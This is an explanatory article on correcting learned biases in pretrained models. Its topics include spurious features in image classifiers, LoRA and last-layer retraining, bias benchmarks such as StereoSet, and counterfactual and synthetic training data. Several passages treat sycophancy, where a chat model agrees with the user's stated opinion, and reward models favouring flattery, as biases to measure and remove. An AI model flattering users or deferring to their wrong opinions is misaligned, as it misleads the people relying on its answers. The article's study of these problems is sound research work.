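# Correcting a specific bias in a large pretrained model with synthetic data and partial retraining

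## What a learned bias is and how it can be corrected without full retraining

A learned bias is a systematic dependence of a model's output on something that should affect it less or not at all. Neural networks pick up such dependences from their training data. The standard laboratory example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset for this task. Its images show birds cut from their original photographs and pasted onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. A network trained on these images learns to use the background as well as the bird, and may well classify a gull in front of a bamboo forest as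 a landbird.

The background is a *spurious feature*, a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The bird is the *core feature*, the cue that determines the label. Examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious feature form a *group*, so Waterbirds has four groups of different sizes. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models, lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

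These group sizes explain most of the failure, because ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly. It would get every image in the two small groups wrong, but those groups hold only 240 images and barely affect the average. A real network does better than this rule but has the same weakness. The standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained scored 97.3% on average on test images and 60.0% in its worst group.

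*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a less artificial case, in which networks for detecting pneumonia relied on metal tokens in the chest X-rays that differed from hospital to hospital. In language models the cue is often social or stylistic. A chat model may agree with whatever opinion the user states (*sycophancy*), and a *reward model*, which is trained on human preferences to score answers, may favour long answers because they are long.

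The definition includes "or not that much" because a model can also be biased by relying too heavily on relevant information. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) studies language models that put too much weight on the latest returns when they forecast share prices. Past returns carry some information about future ones, so the aim is to give the dependence the right size and direction, not necessarily to remove it.

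*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) uses "bias" more broadly, to also include poor performance on a group that is scarce in the data, even without a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, both problems affect the same group, since images of waterbirds on land are rare and have misleading backgrounds.

### How a pretrained network is built

A neural network is a stack of *layers*. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of *weights*, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on. The weights make up nearly all of the model's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. A layer's *activations* are the numbers it outputs for a particular input, and a *feature* is a property of the input that the activations represent, such as the shape of a beak or the texture of bamboo.

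In an image classifier, the *final linear layer* turns the features into a score for each class:

score of class c = w_c · φ(x) + b_c

Here φ(x) is the list of features that the lower layers have computed from image x, w_c holds one weight per feature, and b_c is a constant. (Engineers also call this constant a "bias", but it is unrelated to bias in the sense above.) The model picks the class with the highest score. Suppose the shape of a gull adds 2 points to "waterbird" relative to "landbird", and a forest background subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the model answers "landbird" even though the lower layers detected the gull's shape correctly.

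Kirichenko and colleagues argue that something close to this happens in Waterbirds, where the lower layers represent the bird well but the last layer gives the background too much weight. They also found that the scores for a whole image are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If this diagnosis holds, a correction needs to change only the last layer. However, reweighting that layer cannot supply the core feature if the lower layers never learned it.

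Most language models are *transformers*, which have a more complicated structure. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer has two main parts. In the attention module, a number of *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. After the last layer, an output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. Because the model uses this output layer for every word it produces, it is an awkward place to correct a single tendency. Sycophancy could come from attention heads, MLPs or several layers at once, and its source can't be identified from the architecture alone.

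### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

*Pretraining* sets all of a model's weights, starting from random values. During it, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. According to Thinking Machines' 2025 article *LoRA Without Regret*, the leading models have over a trillion parameters and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, cost about $490 million. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Hardly anyone would repeat such a run to correct one bias. Most people who want the correction could not do so anyway, because they have the finished model but not its training data.

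After pretraining, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on curated answers and human preferences. Gao and colleagues doubt that this stage removes biases, at least for forecasting. They argue that it shapes tone and obedience to instructions, and that the human raters may hold the same mistaken beliefs about share prices as the people who wrote the pretraining text.

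*Fine-tuning* continues training a pretrained model on a much smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The computation resembles small-scale pretraining, and it still needs a lot of memory because the training software stores several extra numbers for each weight it updates. Full fine-tuning also risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which abilities unrelated to the new data get worse.

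The alternative is to freeze part of the network. *Selective fine-tuning* updates only chosen layers, attention heads or parameters. *Last-layer retraining* is the extreme case. It keeps everything below the final linear layer fixed, so training that layer is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting examples into classes. Once Kirichenko and colleagues had computed the features, they could retrain the last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single graphics processor.

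*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes all the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it at Microsoft. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. In GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, d can be 12,288. A square matrix of that size holds about 151 million numbers, whereas B and A at rank 4 hold 98,304 between them. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the behaviour of the original model. Afterwards the developer can add BA into W₀ once and for all, and the corrected model runs no slower than before. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Gao and colleagues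 corrected a model with 32 billion parameters in this way for a few hundred dollars.

Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could store. Correcting one bias takes little data by this measure (one of Gao and colleagues' experiments used about 30,000 examples), so capacity should rarely be the obstacle. The choice of which matrices to adapt may matter more. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights, but Thinking Machines got clearly better results when they included the MLPs, even with about the same number of trainable parameters. Thinking Machines tested on general instruction and reasoning data, however, so applying these findings to bias removal is an inference.

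### New data, restricted retraining and prompting

Correction methods fall into two families. The first changes the training data, using *counter-examples*. These are training examples, usually synthetic, in which the biased cue suggests the wrong answer, such as a waterbird on a forest background or a question in which the user states a false opinion and the correct answer contradicts it. The second restricts which weights training can change, as in last-layer retraining, selective fine-tuning and LoRA.

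Every training run needs both a dataset and a set of trainable weights, so methods that change the data are compatible with methods that limit which weights are trained, and people often combine them. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain the last layer on data that represents every group equally. Gao and colleagues pair LoRA with examples of better forecasts. Wang and Russakovsky, by contrast, change only the data and train all layers.

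Studies disagree about how much of a model can safely be frozen during fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky found that fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning data could correct a bias inherited from pretraining, often with negligible loss of performance. Earlier work by Salman and colleagues had found that inherited biases sometimes survived fine-tuning on data free of them. Wang and Russakovsky think the likely reason is that Salman's group froze some of the layers. Yet Kirichenko and colleagues froze everything except the last layer and still got large improvements. These results are compatible if freezing does harm only when the frozen layers represent the core feature poorly. How well they represent it has to be checked for each model.

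For language models there is a cheaper route than any of these, which is to write the correction into the prompt: ignore the user's opinion, do not assume that recent trends will continue. Prompting needs no training data and no access to the weights, and for a model that its owner offers only as an online service it may be the sole option. (An ordinary image classifier has no prompt to write in.)

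A prompt changes the input but not the weights, so the learned dependence remains and the instruction has to outweigh it in every conversation. In Gao and colleagues' forecasting task, an explicit warning reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested several prompt-based remedies for social stereotypes, and none worked consistently across models, tasks and demographic groups. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. A prompt is still worth trying first, provided someone measures its effect on the bias.

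### When a bias counts as corrected

Suppose that after some further training the bird classifier gets its waterbirds on land right. "Corrected" can then mean any of three things.

1. The biased output is gone on the test used.
2. It stays gone in new contexts and after more training. The classifier copes with snow and desert as well as forest, or a chat model that has stopped flattering users in single questions also holds firm in a long conversation, and the correction survives when somebody later fine-tunes the model for another purpose.
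3. The cause is gone from the model, meaning that the mechanism which produced the biased output no longer exists.

A model can score well on bias tests when its bias is only *masked*, meaning that the biased output disappears on those tests but its cause remains in the model and can produce it again. *Removal* requires both that the bias stays absent under new conditions and that the mechanism behind it is gone. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found language models whose lending decisions looked fair even though the models still carried information about the applicant's group that could affect those decisions.

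Training on counter-examples could mask a bias without removing it, because the training rewards the right output and different changes to the weights can produce that output. Training may weaken the path from the cue to the answer, or it may leave that path intact and add a second one that cancels it only for inputs that resemble the counter-examples. The two outcomes can score identically on a test set of the same kind, so the score alone is not enough to tell them apart. With LoRA, anyone who kept a copy of BA can subtract it and get the old model back, including its bias. This does not make every LoRA correction a mask, since BA may cancel the responsible part of W₀ for all inputs.

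Researchers therefore also look inside the model, often with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect specific information in the model's internal activations. Retraining only the last layer leaves the weights below it unchanged, so a probe on those lower layers will detect the forest background as easily as before. This doesn't prove that the model is still biased, because a model can represent the background without using it in its answer. But the bias could return quickly if someone retrained the last layer on unbalanced data. If a probe finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form too complicated for a small classifier to detect. To show that a cue still affects the output, an experimenter has to alter the relevant activations and see whether the answer changes.

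Some uses don't require removing the bias. Good results on realistic tests may be enough for a classifier with fixed weights and a narrow, well-understood job, but a language model whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune needs a correction that lasts through further training.

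## Measuring the bias and setting the target

A complaint such as "this reward model likes long answers" has to become a number before anyone can tell whether training has helped. The usual number is an average difference. An experimenter takes many inputs, changes one attribute in each, keeps everything else the same and records how far the output moves:

effect of the cue = average of (output with the cue − output without it)

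Statisticians call this the *average treatment effect*. For the bird classifier, the output could be the score for "waterbird", and the change could be a new background behind the same bird. For a chat model, the output could be the probability of the correct answer, and the change could be adding a sentence in which the user endorses a wrong answer.

Comparing existing examples that have the cue with others that lack it, without altering them, can give a misleading measure of the bias. Long answers in a dataset may also be better informed, so a reward model that scores answers only on their information will seem biased toward length.

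A script can swap the background of an image without changing the bird. Text is harder, because lengthening an answer tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used a language model to rewrite text and found that it also corrected typos, which it had not been told to do. Their remedy is to rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewrites. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The opening vowel should not affect a reward model's score. One such review scored −7.6, and a rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, so comparing the rewrite with the original would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points. A second rewrite, which restored the vowel but not the typos, also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

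The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions and that these changes affect the reward independently of the cue. On several leading reward models, the method gave much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement, in which case some developers have been correcting a bias that mostly didn't exist.

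### Worst-group accuracy

Where every example has a known right answer, there is a measurement that needs no altered copies. The evaluator splits the test set into groups, computes the accuracy in each and reports the lowest, which is the *worst-group accuracy*. Here are invented results for a classifier that tells wolves from dogs:

| Group | Test photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
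| Wolf on snow | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Dog on grass | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Dog on snow | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Wolf on grass | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 942 | 94.2% |

The classifier's average accuracy is good, but it gets most wolves on grass wrong. Sagawa and colleagues found a real gap of this size when they trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group. On the training images, its worst-group accuracy was 99.9%, so the gap appeared only on new images.

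Worst-group accuracy requires someone to label the spurious feature in every test example. It also doesn't identify the cause of a failure. For example, a model might do worse on wolves on grass because those photographs are blurrier. Testing the model on pairs of images that differ only in the background can show whether the background is the cause.

### StereoSet's three scores

There is rarely a right answer against which to check a language model for stereotypes, so the common benchmarks compare probabilities. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) has 16,995 items about gender, profession, race and religion, each with a context and three continuations. For example, the options after "Girls tend to be more" are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The model's preferred continuation is the one it gives the higher probability.

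The *stereotype score* (SS) is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, and its ideal value is 50. The *language modelling score* (LMS) is the percentage of comparisons in which it prefers a meaningful continuation to the unrelated one, and its ideal value is 100. Nadeem and colleagues combine them into the idealised CAT score (CAT stands for context association test):

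ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

The formula is designed so that an ideal model scores 100, a model that always or never picks the stereotype scores 0, and a model that guesses at random scores 50.

Suppose a model starts with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 62, so its ICAT is 90 × 38/50 = 68.4. After a correction, its LMS is 80 and its SS is 52, so its ICAT is 80 × 48/50 = 76.8. ICAT has risen by more than 8 points even though the model has become clearly worse at telling sense from nonsense. Nadeem and colleagues reported nearly equal ICAT scores for two very different models. RoBERTa-base, a small model, had an LMS of 68.2 and an SS of 50.5, for an ICAT of 67.5. An ensemble of stronger models had an LMS of 90.5 and an SS of 62.5, for an ICAT of 68.0. Anyone who reports ICAT should therefore report the LMS and SS with it.

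LMS figures from different papers may not be comparable either. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025), which uses these scores in 160 debiasing experiments, gives a formula that counts an item as passed if at least one of the two meaningful continuations scores higher than the unrelated one. A model that ranked the three continuations at random would pass two thirds of the items, so its LMS would be about 67 instead of 50.

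### How much of a change is noise

Chand and colleagues had 976 items on race but only 78 on religion. SS is a percentage of yes-or-no outcomes, so its standard error, the typical size of the error due to having a limited sample, is 100 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a score of 50 on 78 items this gives

100 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 78) ≈ 5.7 points

A model with no overall preference could easily score anywhere from 39 to 61. For the race items, the standard error is 1.6 points.

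An evaluator who runs the same items before and after a correction can estimate the change more precisely by counting the items whose results changed. If eight religion items move from stereotype to anti-stereotype and three move the other way, SS falls by 6.4 points with a standard error of about 4.2, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the items as independent even though StereoSet's religion domain covers only twelve target terms, such as "Muslim" and "Bible".

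A single score pooled across domains can hide bias in the smaller ones. Race and profession make up 85% of Chand and colleagues' items, and the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns that a model can look fairer overall while it remains biased on religion or gender. The wolf-on-grass example has the same problem, and the obvious remedy is to score each domain separately.

### Three possible targets

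A measured dependence counts as bias only relative to a target. The three common targets are no effect, equal likelihood and agreement with a benchmark.

One possible target is for the cue to have no effect on the model's output. This suits cues such as the background of a bird photograph or the name on a loan application. It needs no outside data, and a single pair of inputs that differ only in the cue is enough to show a violation. It works badly when the cue carries information. For example, a user who says that a negotiation will collapse may know something, so a model that adjusts its forecast slightly may be reasoning well.

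In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate sycophancy from the general effect of hearing an opinion by asking the model for the same probability under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. Suppose the answers are 60%, 66% and 78%. The last 12 points are then the sycophantic part, because who holds the opinion should have no effect. This estimate can be too low, because quoting a single outsider may already hint at what the user thinks, as Atwell and colleagues point out. It can also be too high, because a user may be better informed than an anonymous outsider.

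**Equal likelihood** is the target behind an SS of 50. It is the same for every item, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide which stereotypes are partly true. But it is clearly wrong for some items. One StereoSet item has a chef making either "delicious" or "disgusting" food, and Nadeem and colleagues admit that favouring the stereotype is probably useful there. A model that gave "delicious" the higher probability whatever the person's profession would show no effect of profession, but this item would still count towards its stereotype score. An SS of 50 is also only an average, so a model could reach it with strong stereotypes on half the items and strong anti-stereotypes on the rest.

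Gao and colleagues measured the bias against a rational forecast, using number series in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus random noise. For a series centred on zero, the best forecast is ρ times the latest value. The correct weight on the latest value therefore ranges from zero when ρ is 0 to one when ρ is 1, and no single weight suits every series. To detect overreaction, they regressed forecast errors on forecast revisions. A rational forecaster gets a coefficient of zero, and a negative coefficient means that the forecaster revised too far. Before any correction, the language model Qwen3-32B had coefficients between −0.456 (at ρ = 0) and −0.260 (at ρ = 1). Nobody can observe the rational forecast for real shares, so Gao and colleagues used the returns that followed, which are a much noisier standard.

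A benchmark can also come from the model's own answers. Atwell and colleagues ask it how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. Bayes' rule then gives the probability it ought to state once it has the evidence:

P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model assigns an outcome a 50% probability, and assigns a piece of evidence a 60% probability if the outcome occurs and 30% if it doesn't. To be consistent, the model should raise the outcome's probability to 67% after seeing the evidence, so an answer of 90% is an overreaction. This test works for moral questions and others with no agreed answer, but it measures only consistency, so a model with absurd starting beliefs can pass.

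Human judgement can be the benchmark for style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, such as jargon or list formatting. It defines *skew* as the share of pairs in which a model favours the version with more of the feature, and *miscalibration* as the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority. The ideal skew is the human one, which need not be 50%. Reward models and people both strongly favoured lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. An evaluator needs both measures, because a model and a human panel could each pick the longer answer half the time and still disagree on every pair.

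Human judgement is a poor target when the bias came from people. If raters enjoy flattery, a reward model that matches their judgements will score flattery highly. Similarly, a language model that stereotypes as often as people do would still have the bias StereoSet was designed to detect.

### Why test items must differ from training items

If the test items resemble the counter-examples used in training, they cannot show whether the correction works on other inputs. Suppose someone trains a chat model on a thousand arithmetic questions that all begin "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong number. The model may learn to stand by its own answer, or only to ignore whatever follows that phrase. Testing it on a medical question where the user objects halfway through the conversation might show which it learned.

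Gao and colleagues trained on share returns from 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested on 2016 to 2024. The later test period rules out memorised answers, but the test prompts had the same structure as the training prompts, so the test doesn't cover other ways of asking.

Nadeem and colleagues released no training set because StereoSet is meant to measure models that were not trained on it. Other researchers have trained on it anyway. BiasEdit, one of the methods that Chand and colleagues tested, uses StereoSet items to make the stereotype and anti-stereotype equally probable, so a good SS afterwards partly shows that the training met its objective.

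The wording of a prompt can change the bias score. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) kept the three answer options fixed and varied the place, year, style and audience in the prompt. Setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 significantly raised the rate of stereotyped choices in four of six models, by up to 9 points. For one model, specifying an audience unlike the person described in the prompt raised the rate by 13 points. The prompts asked what "most people would consider typical", so some of the 1990 effect may be a fair answer about 1990. Even so, a 5-point correction measured with one framing could be smaller than the effect of changing the framing.

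### Criticisms of stereotype benchmarks

Some critics object to the items themselves. StereoSet's writers were all crowdworkers in the United States, and Nadeem and colleagues concede that some false statements remain. Chand and colleagues cite complaints about spelling, grammar and innocuous "stereotypes". But five other workers checked each StereoSet item, and it was kept only if at least three agreed on the labels. Basu and Chakraborty repeated their analysis on items with at least four votes in agreement, and the effect of the year changed by no more than 0.4 points. Sloppy items are therefore unlikely to have caused the shifts they found, though this doesn't show that the stereotypes are harmful or that people outside the United States hold them.

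A more serious objection is that one pair of sentences is too little to reveal a stereotype. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, examined benchmarks that attach the same attribute to two groups. They give an example from Llama-3.1-8B, using the average log-probability per token, where a higher number means a more probable phrase:

| | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Boys − Girls |
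|---|---|---|---|
| "are good at math" | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| "are bad at math" | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

Taken alone, the top row suggests that the model associates girls with being good at maths, and the bottom row suggests that it associates them with being bad at it, because both phrases are more probable after "Girls". Stepanova and colleagues subtract one difference from the other, −0.33 − (−0.48) = +0.15, which suggests the familiar stereotype that boys are good at maths. Across models and languages, they found contradictions of this kind in 17–30% of the stereotypes they tested. To avoid them, they use all four sentences and average over several paraphrases.

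StereoSet has the opposite limitation because it varies the attribute but keeps the group fixed. A model may assign "soft" a higher probability than "determined" after "Girls tend to be more" partly because "soft" is the more common word. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) also noted this weakness in *Debiasing isn't enough!*. Testing the same options with both "girls" and "boys" would help separate the effect of bias from that of word frequency.

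Kaneko and colleagues' main finding was that scores on such benchmarks correlated only weakly with bias in practical tasks, such as predicting someone's occupation from a biography. This problem is harder to fix. They tested seven language models of the BERT generation, along with versions debiased by three methods. Those models are old and much smaller than today's, but the result is a reason to ask for evidence before assuming that the scores predict behaviour in newer ones. Direct test questions can also miss a bias that appears only in indirect tasks, such as word association.

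Basu and Chakraborty defend stereotype scores as a screening tool. Chand and colleagues chose StereoSet because it separates coherence from stereotyping and covers four domains, which makes it useful for comparing one model before and after a change. But neither argument shows that a better stereotype score means fairer decisions. For a model that screens job applicants, the more relevant measurement is how often its recommendation changes when only the applicant's name is changed.

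## Producing the synthetic counter-examples

A counter-example should break the link between the biased cue and the right answer and change nothing else. For text, people have done this by swapping words, filling in templates (common for sycophancy), and asking a language model to rewrite sentences or, for reward models, whole answers. For images, they now use image generators. All these methods introduce errors, and a model trained on the data can learn the errors along with the correction.

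### Swapping terms

*Counterfactual data augmentation* (CDA) makes a counter-example by changing one attribute of an existing example. Lu, Wu and colleagues named the method and gave it its general form in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018). Their main test case was coreference resolution, which means working out which words in a text refer to the same person. A biased system links "doctor" more strongly to "he" in "The doctor ran because he is late" than to "she" in the same sentence with the pronoun swapped.

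The procedure uses a dictionary of word pairs such as he/she and actor/actress. A script replaces every listed word with its partner, keeps the label, and adds the new example to the original data:

D′ = D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) in D}

Here x is a text, y is its label and c is the swap. Every sentence about a male doctor now has a matching sentence about a female doctor with the same label, so gender no longer helps to predict the label. In one coreference system, CDA cut the measured link between gender and occupation by 66%, and the F1 score on the ordinary test went from 67.2 to 67.4. Lu and colleagues used the augmented data from the start of training, so the result doesn't show that CDA can correct a model that is already trained.

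Swapping gendered words with a dictionary ignores context. It turns "Elizabeth ... she ... queen" into "Elizabeth ... he ... king", an error that *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes. The dictionary also can't determine whether "her" should become "him" or "his". Lu and colleagues used grammatical tags to choose between the two, and left a word alone when it referred to a named person. Avoiding other errors requires knowledge of the world. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example "he has hot flashes because of menopause".

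Such errors may be fairly rare. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports that a hand check of 500 swapped sentences found 22 errors (4.4%), mostly male names paired with "she". Later methods tried to avoid the dictionary. *FairFlow* (2024), for example, trains a model to generate the counterparts and needs neither word lists nor sentence pairs written by people.

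### Rewriting with a larger language model

Fine-tuning on swapped text can damage a language model even when the swaps are grammatical, because it pulls the model's predictions towards text that differs from the pretraining text in its word patterns and often lacks a plausible context. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-step method, Context-CDA, intended to reduce this damage.

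1. A script swaps the gendered words in a collection of news commentary, as in ordinary CDA.
2. A larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rephrases each swapped sentence and adds context while keeping the meaning.
3. A filter discards the 30% of sentences about which the target model (the one to be corrected) is most uncertain.
4. The target model trains on the sentences that remain.

The filter uses *semantic entropy*, a measure of uncertainty about meaning. The software samples several rephrasings of a sentence and puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other. The entropy is low when nearly all the probability falls in one cluster and high when it spreads over many. Sentences with high entropy are candidates for removal.

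Parihar and colleagues tested the method on BERT, DistilBERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are their StereoSet results on gender for two of the models, where the ideal SS is 50 and the ideal LMS and ICAT are 100:

| Model | Training | SS | LMS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 |
| BERT | CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 |
| BERT | Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 |
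| GPT-2 | None | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 |
| GPT-2 | CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 |
| GPT-2 | Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 |

Word swapping alone lowered BERT's LMS by 11 points and left its ICAT below that of the uncorrected model. With rewriting and filtering, BERT's LMS fell by only about one point. The stereotype scores of the two methods differ by about a point, a very small difference on a test of this kind. Context-CDA therefore mainly protected the models' language ability and added little to the debiasing. BERT's stereotype score was still nearly 58, so most of the measured bias remained.

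On practical tasks such as predicting occupations from biographies, Context-CDA mostly did about as well as plain CDA. All five target models are very small by current standards, and the largest has about a billion parameters.

The paper's table includes a competing method, SelfDebias, which adjusts the model's output during generation and has a higher ICAT on both models (68.5 and 73.2). This result is hard to interpret because SelfDebias's LMS on GPT-2 is 87.4, ten points above the uncorrected model's, and a debiasing method is unlikely to improve language ability that much. The figures may come from different scoring set-ups.

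The 30% cut-off was a compromise. Parihar and colleagues found that a 20% cut tended to leave too many noisy sentences, while a 40% cut risked removing useful variety. They also say that the filter may remove valuable complex examples. A target model could well be uncertain about a sentence because the sentence contradicts a stereotype, and the filter would then remove some of the examples most useful for the correction.

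### Generated images and the "looks synthetic" shortcut

An image generator can fill groups that have very few real examples. For Waterbirds, the obvious plan is to generate landbirds on water and waterbirds on land until the background alone no longer predicts the label. With the group sizes given earlier, this takes 3,314 synthetic landbirds on water and 1,001 synthetic waterbirds on land, which gives each background 3,498 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds.

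But nearly all the images in the rare groups are now synthetic. If the network can tell synthetic images from real ones, perhaps from faint artefacts left by the generator, it can learn to predict the bird type that matches the background when the image is real and the other type when it is synthetic. This rule classifies 8,870 of the 9,110 training images (97%) correctly without using any information about the bird itself. A network that follows it is exactly as biased as before on new photographs, because they are all real.

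*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer) proves that adding synthetic images cannot close this loophole if they differ from the real ones in distribution, because the real images are still in the training set, and among them the background predicts the label as well as before. This holds even if the synthetic set is balanced, with every group equally large. The theorem is only about the data, though, and doesn't show that a network will actually use the loophole.

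To fix this, they train the network in two stages, first on only synthetic images, with every group equally represented, and then on only the real, biased images. Because all the images in a stage are of the same kind, the network cannot use whether an image is synthetic to predict the label.

Qraitem and colleagues compared the options on SpuCo Animals, a dataset of birds and dogs with misleading backgrounds. They generated the synthetic images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a short prompt that named the background and the class. The figures are averages over versions of the dataset in which 95% to 99.9% of each class had its usual background:

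| Training data and order | Worst-group accuracy | Mean accuracy over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Synthetic only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Real plus a balanced synthetic set, mixed | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Real plus synthetic images that even out the groups, mixed | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Real first, then synthetic | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Synthetic first, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

The two mixed networks also did worse than the two-stage network on synthetic test images, and they represented real and synthetic images in visibly separate clusters. Both findings are consistent with the mixed networks using different cues for the two kinds of image, although separate clusters alone would not prove it.

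The "real first, then synthetic" row is the most relevant to someone who already has a biased classifier, because that classifier has already trained on real data. That order nearly doubled worst-group accuracy compared with real data only, but it fell 13 points short of the recommended order. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the synthetic images when it trains on them last. Anyone who still has the real data and a classifier of this size (ResNet50, small by today's standards) may do better to start again with synthetic images. AIM-Fair, which fine-tunes on generated faces, instead limits which parameters the fine-tuning can change.

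Another option is to mix the real and synthetic data but treat "synthetic" as part of the group definition, so that the training method balances synthetic landbirds on water separately from real ones. Across three datasets, this raised worst-group accuracy from 52.6% to 69.0% when the synthetic set in the mixture was balanced. The two-stage method did only slightly better, reaching 70.3% without further balancing, but it was simpler and didn't double the number of groups, some of which already had very few images.

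Balancing the synthetic images mattered a good deal. On CelebA-HQ, where the task was to detect smiling and the misleading cue was gender, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images, 69.6% with synthetic images that copied the bias of the real data, and 82.3% with balanced ones. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from adding images, and the rest came from balancing them.

The generated images may be less balanced than the prompts. Stable Diffusion has social biases, and models like it sometimes fail to combine the elements of a prompt, for example by putting a bird on its usual background instead of the one in the prompt. *From Fake to Real (FFR)* (2023), an earlier version of the work, fine-tuned a separate copy of the generator for each value of the misleading cue, so that it wouldn't relearn the bias from the data. A sample of the images is worth checking by eye in any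 case.

### How much balance is needed

Perfect balance may be unnecessary. Wang and Russakovsky varied the composition of small fine-tuning sets and measured how much bias the resulting models had. One of their tasks was to detect bags under the eyes in CelebA portraits. They set a *correlation level*, defined as

number of women with the attribute / (number of women with it + number of men with it)

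This percentage is the share of women among images with eye bags, not among all images. The dataset had equal numbers of men and women overall, so 50% would mean no correlation between gender and eye bags. At 20%, four out of five people with eye bags are men. In a set with 200 images of eye bags, moving from 20% to 30% means replacing 20 men with women.

Bias was measured as the false-positive rate for women minus the rate for men. At a correlation level of 20%, a network pretrained with MoCo had a difference of −0.46, meaning that among people without eye bags, it wrongly reported them 46 percentage points more often for men than for women. At 30%, the difference shrank to −0.27, while the AUC, a measure of how well the network ranks images with the attribute above images without it, stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the difference was only −0.05, but the AUC fell to 0.85.

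Some of that fall in accuracy may be harmless. The test set kept its correlation level of 20%, so guessing from gender still helped. A model that stops using gender will lose some accuracy even if it recognises eye bags no worse than before.

Wang and Russakovsky also tried reweighting existing images, which needs no new data. Moving from 20% to 30% by reweighting reduced the difference from −0.45 to −0.34, a smaller reduction than adding new images achieved. The images were real photographs, so synthetic ones might need larger changes to have the same effect, and they bring the shortcut described above. Larger changes were needed when the fine-tuning set had only 128 images instead of 1,024.

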